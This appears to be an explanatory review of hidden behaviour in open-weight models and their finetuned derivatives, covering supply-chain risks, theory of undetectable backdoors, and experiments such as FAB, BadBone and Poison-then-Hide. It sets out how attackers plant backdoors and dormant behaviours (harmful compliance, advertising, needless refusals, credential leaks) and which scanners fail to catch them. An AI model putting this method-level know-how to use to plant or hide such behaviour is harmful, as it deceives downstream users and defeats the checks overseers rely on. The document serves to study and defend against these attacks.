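# Defences Against Hidden Behaviour in Open-Weight Models and Their Finetuned Derivatives

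## Background: open weights, finetuning and hidden behaviour

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download the weights and run, study or change the model on their own computers. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which are families of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and usually offers the model only through an online service.

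Hidden behaviour is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that ordinary use does not reveal. A coding assistant might work well for months and then leak a password when its input contains a certain phrase. People routinely build new models from published ones, so behaviour planted in one model can reach products whose makers have never heard of whoever planted it.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. The company updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month,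 because even if it stopped distributing the files, people would keep the copies they already had. Developers also cannot monitor how people use those copies or stop them from switching off the filters that came with the model. Openness does help defenders in one respect, because outsiders can examine the weights directly instead of relying on the developer's account of them.

### From developer to product

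Many organisations and people may handle a model before it reaches a product. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* reports that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, addresses its guidance to the actors who build, host, adapt and serve open models. A hypothetical but typical case shows what each of them could do.

A laboratory trains a general-purpose language model on a large amount of text, much of it from the web. At this stage, the laboratory or a single employee could plant hidden behaviour in the model, and so could an outsider who gets poisoned text into the training data. For example, the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains that many datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

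The laboratory then uploads the model to a public repository, usually Hugging Face, the largest one. Anyone can download the files, alter them and upload them again under their own name. Besides the weights, the package normally includes a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the user's message into the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) showed that whoever redistributes a model can plant harmful behaviour in the template without changing the weights, and that Hugging Face's automated security scans did not detect it.

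A small company that wants a model for medical questions can finetune the laboratory's model, which means continuing its training on a much smaller dataset suited to the task. The laboratory's model is then the base model, and the company's version is a derivative. The company can train all the weights, or it can use LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones. This added set is called an adapter, and because its file is small, people share adapters much as they share whole models. People also merge models by combining the weights of two or more into one set, usually without further training. Hidden behaviour could therefore also come from the finetuner, the supplier of the dataset, the maker of the adapter or the maker of any model used in a merge.

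A hobbyist now compresses the medical model so that it fits on a laptop. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16. The rounding changes the model slightly, and an attacker can exploit the change. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes earlier work in which a model behaved normally at full precision but maliciously once an unsuspecting user had quantized it. Adapters can be used for the same kind of attack. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) presents one that activates when the user attaches it to a quantized base model. As a defence, it proposes testing the adapter on both the full-precision base and the exact quantized base that will be deployed.

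At the end of the route, a software firm builds the compressed model into a product that reads files and sends messages. The firm may know little more about the model than the name on the download page, and that name can mislead. According to public documentation, some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models descend from Alibaba's Qwen weights, while others descend from Llama or from NVIDIA's own work. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* calls this "provenance entanglement", where provenance means a model's origin and the record of what people did to it. NVIDIA documents its borrowing, but plenty of uploaders presumably don't, and then neither the firm nor a court can easily establish who introduced a fault. Casper and colleagues argue that long supply chains give any single actor more chances to insert something and blur who is accountable.

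### Backdoors, dormant behaviour and safeguards that wear off

Discussions of unsafe derivatives tend to run together three problems that call for different defences.

The oldest kind of hidden behaviour is the backdoor, which appears when the input contains a particular trigger. According to NIST's glossary, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise users would stumble on it and grow suspicious. Li and colleagues list triggers that consist of long text templates, topics, or cues that carry over from one language to another, so there may be no suspicious string for a defender to find. Planting a backdoor takes few resources. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. When the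 researchers ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, it handed over a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared.

A backdoor of this kind is already active in the file the victim downloads, so anyone who guesses the trigger can set it off immediately. Because ordinary finetuning can overwrite it, attackers have worked on backdoors that survive finetuning.

Dormant behaviour stays absent until someone finetunes or otherwise alters the model. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed with small language models that an attacker can create such behaviour by simulating a user's finetuning while preparing the model. The attacker does not need to know which dataset the user will choose, or to do anything after uploading the model. Once active, the behaviour in the experiments (advertising, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones)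 appeared in response to ordinary prompts, with no special phrase. Dormant behaviour is the hardest case for a defender because it exists only in the altered model, so a tester could try every imaginable prompt on the downloaded one and find nothing.

The two kinds can also combine. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in image-recognition models that the attacker suppresses before release and the victim's finetuning restores. A model change may also activate a behaviour that was designed for a different kind of change. The attack in *All-in-One* (2026) was not aimed at finetuning, but finetuning on encyclopaedia text activated the behaviour within 100 training steps, while finetuning on programming exercises activated it barely or not at all.

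The remaining problem has no attacker. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and later finetuning can weaken this training even if the data are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported the effect for common, benign datasets and found it weaker than the effect of deliberately harmful data. Li and colleagues prefer the word "drift" to "weakening" because finetuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the effect because they needed untampered models for comparison. Their clean copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 4.4% of harmful test requests before finetuning, 11.0% after finetuning on general instructions and 42.7% after finetuning on programming exercises. But a smaller model from the same family became slightly safer after finetuning on medical questions, as its compliance rate fell from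 13.9% to 8.8%.

These figures show that the effects of finetuning can be mistaken for sabotage, since the rise from 4% to 43% occurred in a clean model. The tampered version reached 89.9% after finetuning on the same programming data, so the tampering is clear only in comparison with a clean model given the same finetuning. Many users lack a clean reference model that they have reason to trust. The cause of the rise matters a great deal to a repository deciding whether to ban an uploader, though it may not matter much to a user who only wants to avoid shipping an unsafe product.

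Hidden behaviour can also come from poisoned examples in the user's own finetuning data, in which case inspecting the base model will not reveal it.

### Where a defence can act

The earliest opportunity to catch hidden behaviour is before release, when the developer can screen training data, have outsiders search the model, and finetune a copy on ordinary data to see what emerges. One careful test at this stage protects everyone who later uses or finetunes the model, but it depends on the developer's honesty, because a malicious developer will not report hidden behaviour.

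At download, the user can check where the files come from and then examine them. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend this order in joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, because a cryptographic signature can confirm that the files are the ones the publisher released, whereas "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". The argument is sound, but if the publisher planted the hidden behaviour, the compromised model will still carry a valid signature. The user therefore also has reason to run a scanner, an automatic procedure that examines a model for signs of hidden behaviour.

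During finetuning, the user can limit how far the weights move or mix in examples of safe behaviour. Afterwards, the user can test the model, try to repair it, and monitor it in deployment. Tests should cover the version that will be deployed, after any compression, because quantization can activate hidden behaviour. NIST also advises treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that a bad output can do little damage, a precaution that doesn't depend on detecting the hidden behaviour.

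Records and rules can also help trace a backdoor and establish who is responsible for it, though they do not remove it. Statistical tests can indicate whether one model descends from another, and licences and laws can require people to disclose what they changed.

A defender's options at each stage depend on access. Li and colleagues distinguish defenders who hold all the weights, those who hold only an adapter, those who see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, and those who see only its final text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model holds the weights but seldom the training data, while a customer of the finished product usually sees only text. Li and colleagues also paired attacks from one stage with defences from another and found that a defence built for a single stage rarely worked against attacks from other stages. This is a reason to defend at more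 than one stage, but it does not show which combination of defences is worth the money.

### How to read the error rates

Experiments on attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Test inputs for a backdoor contain the trigger, while those for dormant behaviour are ordinary prompts tried after finetuning. The rate needs a baseline because a model that nobody has attacked can score above zero, as the clean Llama did at 4.4%. Even a low rate can be a success for the attacker, for example if an advertiser gets an advertisement into one answer out of ten.

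Experiments on scanners count models rather than inputs. Recall is the share of compromised models that the scanner catches. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged models that are actually compromised. Recall and the false positive rate depend on the scanner and the kind of model and attack. Precision also depends on how common compromised models are, and people tend to misjudge this effect.

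Suppose a repository holds 1,000,000 models, of which 100 are compromised. The total is plausible, since Gloaguen and colleagues put the number of finetuned models on sharing platforms in the millions, but the number of compromised models is an assumption. Suppose also that a scanner has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Invented example | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
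| Compromised models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All models | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 alarms 90 are real, so precision is 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 uploaders whom the repository confronted would be innocent. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are compromised, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

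The scanner would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of its current rate, for half of its alarms in this repository to be correct.

The scanner is still somewhat useful because it has cut a million candidates to about ten thousand, which a slower and more expensive test could then check. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because two scanners that rely on similar signs will probably flag the same clean models.

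For the same reason, a scanner's precision in the laboratory may not hold in a repository. On a test set of 100 compromised and 100 clean models, the same scanner would raise about 90 real alarms and one false one, a precision of 99%. A small test set also cannot show that a false positive rate is low enough. Researchers who test a scanner on 100 clean models and see no false alarms can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below roughly 3%. In the repository of a million models, a 3% rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms.

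## Theory: what can be proved about finding and removing hidden behaviour

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to feed the model random inputs and check for unusual behaviour. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000⁴ = 10²⁰ possible four-token triggers. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years, and each additional token multiplies the time by 100,000.

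Testers who have a model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input make a suspicious output more likely, and use this to search for the trigger. Some triggers, such as a writing style, are also easier to find because they appear in more inputs than a fixed phrase does. The theoretical question is whether an attacker can remove every such clue, leaving testers with nothing much better than blind search. Most of the results below use tools from cryptography, which aims to create problems that are hard in this way.

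### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The attacker trains the model and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes brute-force search.

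One theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues concerns testers who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and takes over the output when it finds one. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the key can produce one. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. This holds for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), which is about as weak an assumption as cryptography has. Reading the weights does not help find an input on which the two models differ, but it might well reveal the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. A defender with the weights could therefore know that a model has a backdoor and still be unable to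 trigger it.

Their theorem for testers who see the weights is much narrower. It covers networks with a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random weights. To detect the tampering, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. This guarantee is strong within its range and holds even if the tester also has the training data. But the key is easy to steal, because the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret quantity to every input, and anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out that quantity.

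*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to networks with many layers. The first layer is again random and untrained, and it compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The developer may train the later layers, provided that they neither magnify nor shrink the differences between inputs too much. Even with unlimited computing power, a scanner's recall can then exceed its false positive rate by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into a hundred, this limit is one percentage point, so a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would catch at most about 2% of the tampered ones.

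However, the attacker gains only the ability to produce, for any input, a different input to which the model responds almost identically. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, but the attacker knows some of them, while nobody else can find any in a reasonable time. An attacker could use this to defeat an image filter, but that is very different from making a coding assistant leak passwords.

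Neither theorem covers a language model such as Llama or Qwen, whose developers train the whole network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof compares the tampered weights with honest weights, which follow a known random distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) therefore offers no full proof of undetectability for its backdoor for modern networks, although the backdoor withstood defences based on the weights in experiments.

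Kalavasis and colleagues extend the theory to language models through obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can work out how. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the result far from practical. The comparison works only if even the honest models contain obfuscated components, which developers have no ordinary reason to include.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

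A defender who cannot judge a model in general may still be able to judge a single input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this task as a game. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the tampered function with the trigger, and must tell which, given the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make detection impossible.

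With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with probability about 1 − *dε*, up to a constant factor in front of *dε*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains several fresh models on them, and takes a vote among these models on the input being checked. The random inputs are unlikely to include the trigger, so most of the fresh models do not learn the backdoor, and a disagreement between their vote and the suspect function's answer reveals it.

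Rarity makes a trigger hard to find by search, but here it helps the defender. If *d* were a trillion and the tampered function differed on one input in 10²⁰, *dε* would be 10⁻⁸. However, the procedure behind this bound takes exponential time. For defenders with realistic computers, Christiano and colleagues proved that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. Some classes that cannot be learned efficiently can still be defended efficiently. But they also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits, if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so this result is a concern for them too, although ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated circuit in the proof.

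The paper also contains a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no tests, and in a tree of limited size a random input seldom leads to a very long chain. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag the input if its chain is very long. This works because the defender can see how the tree reached its answer, not only the answer. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences in other kinds of model but have few examples.

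### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* whether a defender needs to detect a backdoor. They compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea goes back to work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results so that *u* cancels out. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. The most common answer over many repetitions is therefore almost certainly correct, even though the user never learns which inputs the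 program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that something similar works for a suspect model if the model is accurate on average and the true relationship between inputs and correct answers has a suitable form. They assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, and the defender can check the model's average accuracy on a few trusted examples.

The easiest case is a relationship that is close to linear. The defender picks random points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates to the input. The attacker may have corrupted the model's outputs at that input and all around it, but cannot have corrupted most random points without ruining the model's accuracy. Repeating this and taking the median gives an uncorrupted output. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables *n*, whereas learning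 the relationship from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to *n*.

The drawback is that, in the linear case with *n* variables, the basic method multiplies errors in the model's answers by about 20*n*. For a polynomial of degree *d* (here the highest power in the formula), the factor is of the order of (*nd*²)^*d*. With 1,000 variables and degree 3, this is about 7 × 10¹¹ before constants, so the cleaned answers would be useful only if the suspect model were almost perfect.

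The remaining case is functions of bit strings. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether a certain set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A function is "Fourier-heavy" if every parity that occurs in the sum has a substantial weight. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Any sufficiently accurate model of a Fourier-heavy function must contain the same parities, whoever built it. The defender can therefore identify the parities from the suspect model and re-estimate their weights from trusted data, which yields an entire clean model.

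These results are a long way from applying to language models. The proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a region or over all strings of bits, and that the output is a number or a label. Prompts are far from evenly spread, and nobody has shown that good replies to them follow a polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for all data, because if the correct answers have no structure, cleaning a model takes about as many examples as training a new one. Language has structure, but whether it is the kind these methods need is an open question, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their own evidence preliminary.

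A cruder remedy, described in the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, is to add random noise to several copies of the input and average the model's answers. This neutralises any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by less than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

### Does undetectable in principle mean that scanning is pointless?

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist for certain kinds of model, but not that attackers use them. A scanner only has to catch the backdoors that people plant, and none of the theorems implies that a backdoor like the one ProjectDiscovery put into Qwen would escape inspection.

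The theorems also assume a particular kind of attacker. The constructions that hide a backdoor from testers with the weights require the attacker to control the random numbers at the start of training, so the attacker has to be the original developer. Someone who downloads a published model, alters it and uploads it again is in a weaker position, because anyone can subtract the original weights from the altered ones. Honest finetuning also changes the weights, so a difference does not prove malice, but defenders can use it to decide where to look.

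Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who work through poisoned training data. The theorem covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, meaning the attacker's choice of which inputs to pair with the malicious response. If these examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover the trigger rule by rerunning the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko reports the same pattern in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

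This result helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger. Those might come from an earlier incident, after which the defender could block the whole family of triggers instead of one phrase, but the theorem gives no way to detect the first attack. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as a malicious publisher of an open-weight model could. Draguns and colleagues did this in a 2024 construction that Kaneko cites.

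So scanning is worthwhile, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour if a capable developer wanted to hide it. More information about training would help. Christiano and colleagues note that, in their impossibility proof, a defender given the secret key used to build the function could easily find the trigger. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that developers could prove cryptographically that they had trained a model as promised. Such a proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and code, and producing it would take considerably more computation than the training itself.

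### Dormant behaviour

The theorems on detection concern a model that stays as it is, whereas a defender who suspects dormant behaviour can finetune a copy.

The closest result is another theorem in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, which shows how to convert any neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same output on every input but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. They proved it to show that a backdoor can survive a user's finetuning. A user would presumably notice a model that learns nothing, but most natural versions of their signature backdoor also survive finetuning. The theorem also confirms that prompting alone cannot show how a model will behave after finetuning, because the two networks give the same outputs before training but only the original changes during it.

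Trial finetuning puts the defender in a better position, as the definition of undetectability implies. If a backdoor is undetectable to testers with the weights, no efficient procedure can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one. Finetuning a copy on ordinary data and then giving it ordinary prompts is an efficient procedure. If the planted behaviour then appears clearly more often than it does in honest models after the same finetuning, the trial has distinguished them. An attacker therefore cannot make a dormant behaviour undetectable in this sense if it reliably appears for ordinary users who finetune on ordinary data. Gloaguen and colleagues planted a dormant behaviour of this kind, so a trial can in principle expose it.

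An attacker could get around this argument by designing the behaviour to appear only after finetuning on one kind of data. The defender would have to guess which kind, though the attack would reach fewer victims. Finetuning could also activate a backdoor that still needs a trigger, and the defender would again have to search among 10²⁰ phrases. The trial also needs a clean reference model, and very few people can afford to train a large language model for this purpose.

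## Experiments that plant behaviour which finetuning switches on

Gloaguen and colleagues showed that planting dormant behaviour in small language models is practical. They presented their attack, FAB (Finetuning-activated Adversarial Behaviors), at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Other researchers have built similar attacks on image-recognition models and tested more of the existing scanners against them.

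### How FAB hides a behaviour

An attacker using FAB further trains a clean model to look normal on release but misbehave after somebody finetunes it, whatever data and settings that person chooses.

To make the model look normal, the attacker keeps a clean copy and penalises differences between the two models' predictions on ordinary text and on prompts that would reveal the planted behaviour. If the goal is to weaken refusals, for example, the model learns to keep refusing harmful requests until it is finetuned.

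The attacker simulates a user's finetuning during training so that the model will misbehave after a user finetunes it. At each training step, the attacker makes a temporary copy of the model, finetunes it briefly on general-purpose instructions and measures how strongly it shows the planted behaviour. The attacker then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will show the behaviour more strongly after finetuning. This is a form of meta-learning, which researchers normally use to help models adapt quickly to new tasks.

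The user will finetune with different data and settings from those the attacker simulated, so the attacker also adds random noise to the weights and trains the model to misbehave with the noise present. In one experiment, leaving out the noise cut the share of answers containing an advertisement from 43.6% to 10.8%. Adding noise without simulating finetuning did not work.

The training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

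loss = *a* · *D*(*θ*) + *b* · *M*(finetuned *θ*) + *c* · *M*(*θ* + noise).

Here *θ* is the weights the attacker will release, *D* measures how far the model differs from the clean copy, and *M* is small when a model shows the planted behaviour. Only *D* describes the released model as it stands, and the attacker has made *D* small. Safety tests and public leaderboards measure much the same thing, so the model passes them. The planted behaviour appears at weights near *θ*, which a tester can reach only by changing the model, whether by finetuning it or, as Gloaguen and colleagues found, by adding noise or compressing it heavily.

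The attack is also cheap at this scale. Tampering with a model of 1 billion parameters took about three and a half hours.

### What finetuning activated

Gloaguen and colleagues tampered with Microsoft's Phi-2 and the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3.2. They tested no larger models. They then finetuned each model as a user would, for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets, and did the same with clean models. To detect the planted advertisement, they looked for mentions of McDonald's in answers to 1,500 ordinary prompts. A separate language model judged whether answers were refusals or complied with harmful requests.

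| Answers showing the behaviour (%) | Before finetuning | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advertising, tampered Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Advertising, clean Phi-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful compliance, tampered Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Harmful compliance, clean Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
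| Needless refusal, tampered Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 | not tested |
| Needless refusal, clean Llama-3.2-1B | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.1 | not tested |

The advertising result is the easiest to interpret because clean models almost never mention McDonald's. Clean models do comply with some harmful requests after finetuning, so the tampered model's compliance rate should be compared with that of a clean model finetuned on the same data. After finetuning on mathematical data, the tampered model complied with 94.7% of harmful requests, its highest rate, and the clean model with 24.2%. The clean model's highest rate, 42.7%, came from a different dataset. Before finetuning, the tampered model was slightly safer than the clean one.

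The attempt to cause needless refusals mostly failed. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest this is because instruction data teach a model to answer questions, which counteracts a planted tendency to refuse. General instruction data also suppressed the advertising, presumably because they contain thousands of answers without advertisements. They did much less to prevent harmful compliance, perhaps because ordinary finetuning already pushes a model towards it.

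A further experiment tested advertising that was meant to appear only after finetuning, and only when the prompt contained a certain keyword. After finetuning, the tampered model advertised in up to 68.1% of its answers to prompts with the keyword and at most 0.4% of its answers to prompts without it.

Attackers can also give people a reason to download the model. Gloaguen and colleagues made an altered version of Llama-3.2-3B that scored 48% on a test of Galician, compared with 42% for the clean model. Most models handle Galician poorly, so people who need it might well choose the altered model. After finetuning on medical questions, the altered model included advertising in 92.3% of its answers.

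### How far the user's settings matter

Gloaguen and colleagues' measurements support a weaker claim than their description of FAB as "remarkably robust to finetuning choices made by the user". They repeated the advertising experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, changing one setting at a time and averaging over five runs. The learning rate in the table controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the optimizer is the rule that calculates those steps.

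| Change to the user's finetuning | Advertising after medical questions (%) | After programming (%) | After mathematics (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (standard settings) | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Adapter (LoRA) instead of all weights | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
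| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| SGD optimizer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradual start, then linear decline in learning rate | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Gradual start, then curved decline in learning rate | 17.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 |

Every change reduced the attack's success rate on every dataset. The rate stayed above 10% in only 6 of the 27 combinations of changed setting and dataset, and fell below 2% in 11. The drop with adapters matters most in practice, because many people with modest hardware finetune by training an adapter. Some of the other low rates may have occurred because finetuning barely changed the model. SGD, for instance, usually needs a much higher learning rate than the other two optimizers.

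The attack is still a concern because the standard settings are close to the defaults of Hugging Face's widely used training software, so users who keep the defaults are the most exposed. An attacker who publishes one model to thousands of users also does not need the attack to work on most of them. A rate of 3% or 4% is far above that of a clean model, but it may be low enough for a brief test to miss. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that the advertising appeared after other kinds of training, including in 12.0% of answers after the user had trained the model to prefer some answers over others.

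These tests cover only one model and one planted behaviour. Harmful compliance may be less sensitive to settings, since even clean models drift towards it, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not test this.

Surprisingly, the attack worked worst in these experiments when the user's data resembled the data the attacker had used to simulate finetuning. When the attacker simulated finetuning with medical questions, for example, the model advertised in 2.1% of answers after the user finetuned on medical questions and in 7.1% after the user finetuned on mathematics. Defenders therefore have reason to try finetuning on several kinds of data, since a single popular dataset could be the one that fails to activate the behaviour.

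### Lower benchmark scores as a warning

Tampering lowered some of the models' benchmark scores enough for a careful user to measure. The Llama-3.2-3B with dormant harmful compliance scored 42.7% on a programming benchmark, down from 56.7%, and 56.4% on mathematical word problems, down from 68.5%. The Phi-2 with dormant advertising lost about ten points on science questions. Gloaguen and colleagues regard the models as close to the originals on most benchmarks, counting a score as close if it reaches 85% of the original. Several scores are close, but the two Llama scores fall short of that threshold.

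These losses are most useful as a warning when an uploader claims to offer an unmodified copy of a known model. The user can then compare its scores with the published ones, although comparing the files would be simpler. A model presented as a new derivative may have no published scores to compare against, and honest finetuning can lower scores just as much. When Gloaguen and colleagues finetuned the clean Llama-3.2-3B on programming exercises, its score on the programming benchmark fell from 56.7% to 34.8%. An attacker can also improve performance on the one task that users are likely to check, as the Galician model shows.

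### Dormant backdoors in image models

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that users adapt through visual prompt learning. The user leaves the weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels, called a visual prompt, which is added around every image to adapt the model to a new task. For example, a model that recognises everyday objects can classify satellite photographs when given a suitable border.

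The backdoor needs both the learned border and a trigger, a small white square in the corner of the image. The attacker builds it by alternately training a border, as a user would, and training the model to respond to the square when that border is present. With ResNet50, a standard image model, the square sent 98.66% of everyday photographs to the attacker's chosen category, compared with 12.44% in a clean model adapted the same way. The results for house numbers and satellite images were similar. In the CIFAR-10 version of the attack, the square sent only 0.10% of images to the target category when there was no border, the same rate as in a clean model. The weights never change after release, so comparing the model before and after adaptation would not reveal the backdoor.

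The user might even be pleased with the tampered model, which reached 91.04% accuracy on the everyday photographs, compared with 51.58% for a clean model. The tampered model did better because the attacker had already trained it on similar images, but it lost about four points on its original task.

The attacker has to guess roughly what kind of data the user will use. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with a different collection of everyday photographs, it still succeeded 97.64% of the time. When they prepared it with faces, it succeeded 79.26% of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.50% of ordinary images correctly, which any user would notice.

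Ordinary finetuning of all the weights activates the backdoor in *Poison-then-Hide*. Its trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The attacker designs the pattern to work on several simulated finetuned models, trains the backdoor together with the task the victim is expected to need, and then trains the model to ignore the pattern. In a ResNet50 the victim finetuned on satellite scenes, the attack success rate rose from 0.01% before finetuning to 87.05% afterwards. In CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions, it rose from 6.11% to 60.41%.

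Finetuning with adapters gave no protection in the single run that tested it. The attack succeeded 54.98% of the time on a small image model, about as often as after full finetuning. The attack failed when the victim's images looked very different from the attacker's. A version prepared with photographs of house numbers changed the answer for 45.22% of images when the victim also finetuned on house numbers, but for only 0.04% when the victim used handwritten digits. The researchers acknowledge that their mathematics does not explain why finetuning restores the suppressed backdoor, so nobody can yet predict when it will.

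### Which scanners and repairs worked

The two attacks were tested against defences that other researchers had designed for ordinary backdoors. Some are scanners, some try to repair the model, and one, DeDe, filters suspicious inputs. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives the results for BadBone, and *Poison-then-Hide* gives those for the finetuning attack.

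| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (scanner) | BadBone | Rated all six tampered models clean |
| Neural Cleanse | Poison-then-Hide | Flagged none of five dormant models and one of five finetuned ones |
| ABS (scanner) | BadBone | Rated all six tampered models clean |
| MNTD (scanner) | BadBone | Caught the larger models with high probability, missed most of the others |
| DECREE (scanner) | Poison-then-Hide | Flagged none, before or after finetuning |
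| CLP (repair) | BadBone | Suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use |
| D-BR (repair) | BadBone | Left the backdoor in place |
| Fine-Pruning (repair) | Poison-then-Hide | Reduced the backdoor, which partly returned after more finetuning |
| MIMIC (repair) | Poison-then-Hide | Cut attack success below 4%, but finetuning restored it to as much as 47% |
| MARTINI (repair) | Poison-then-Hide | Left attack success at 81.50% after further finetuning |
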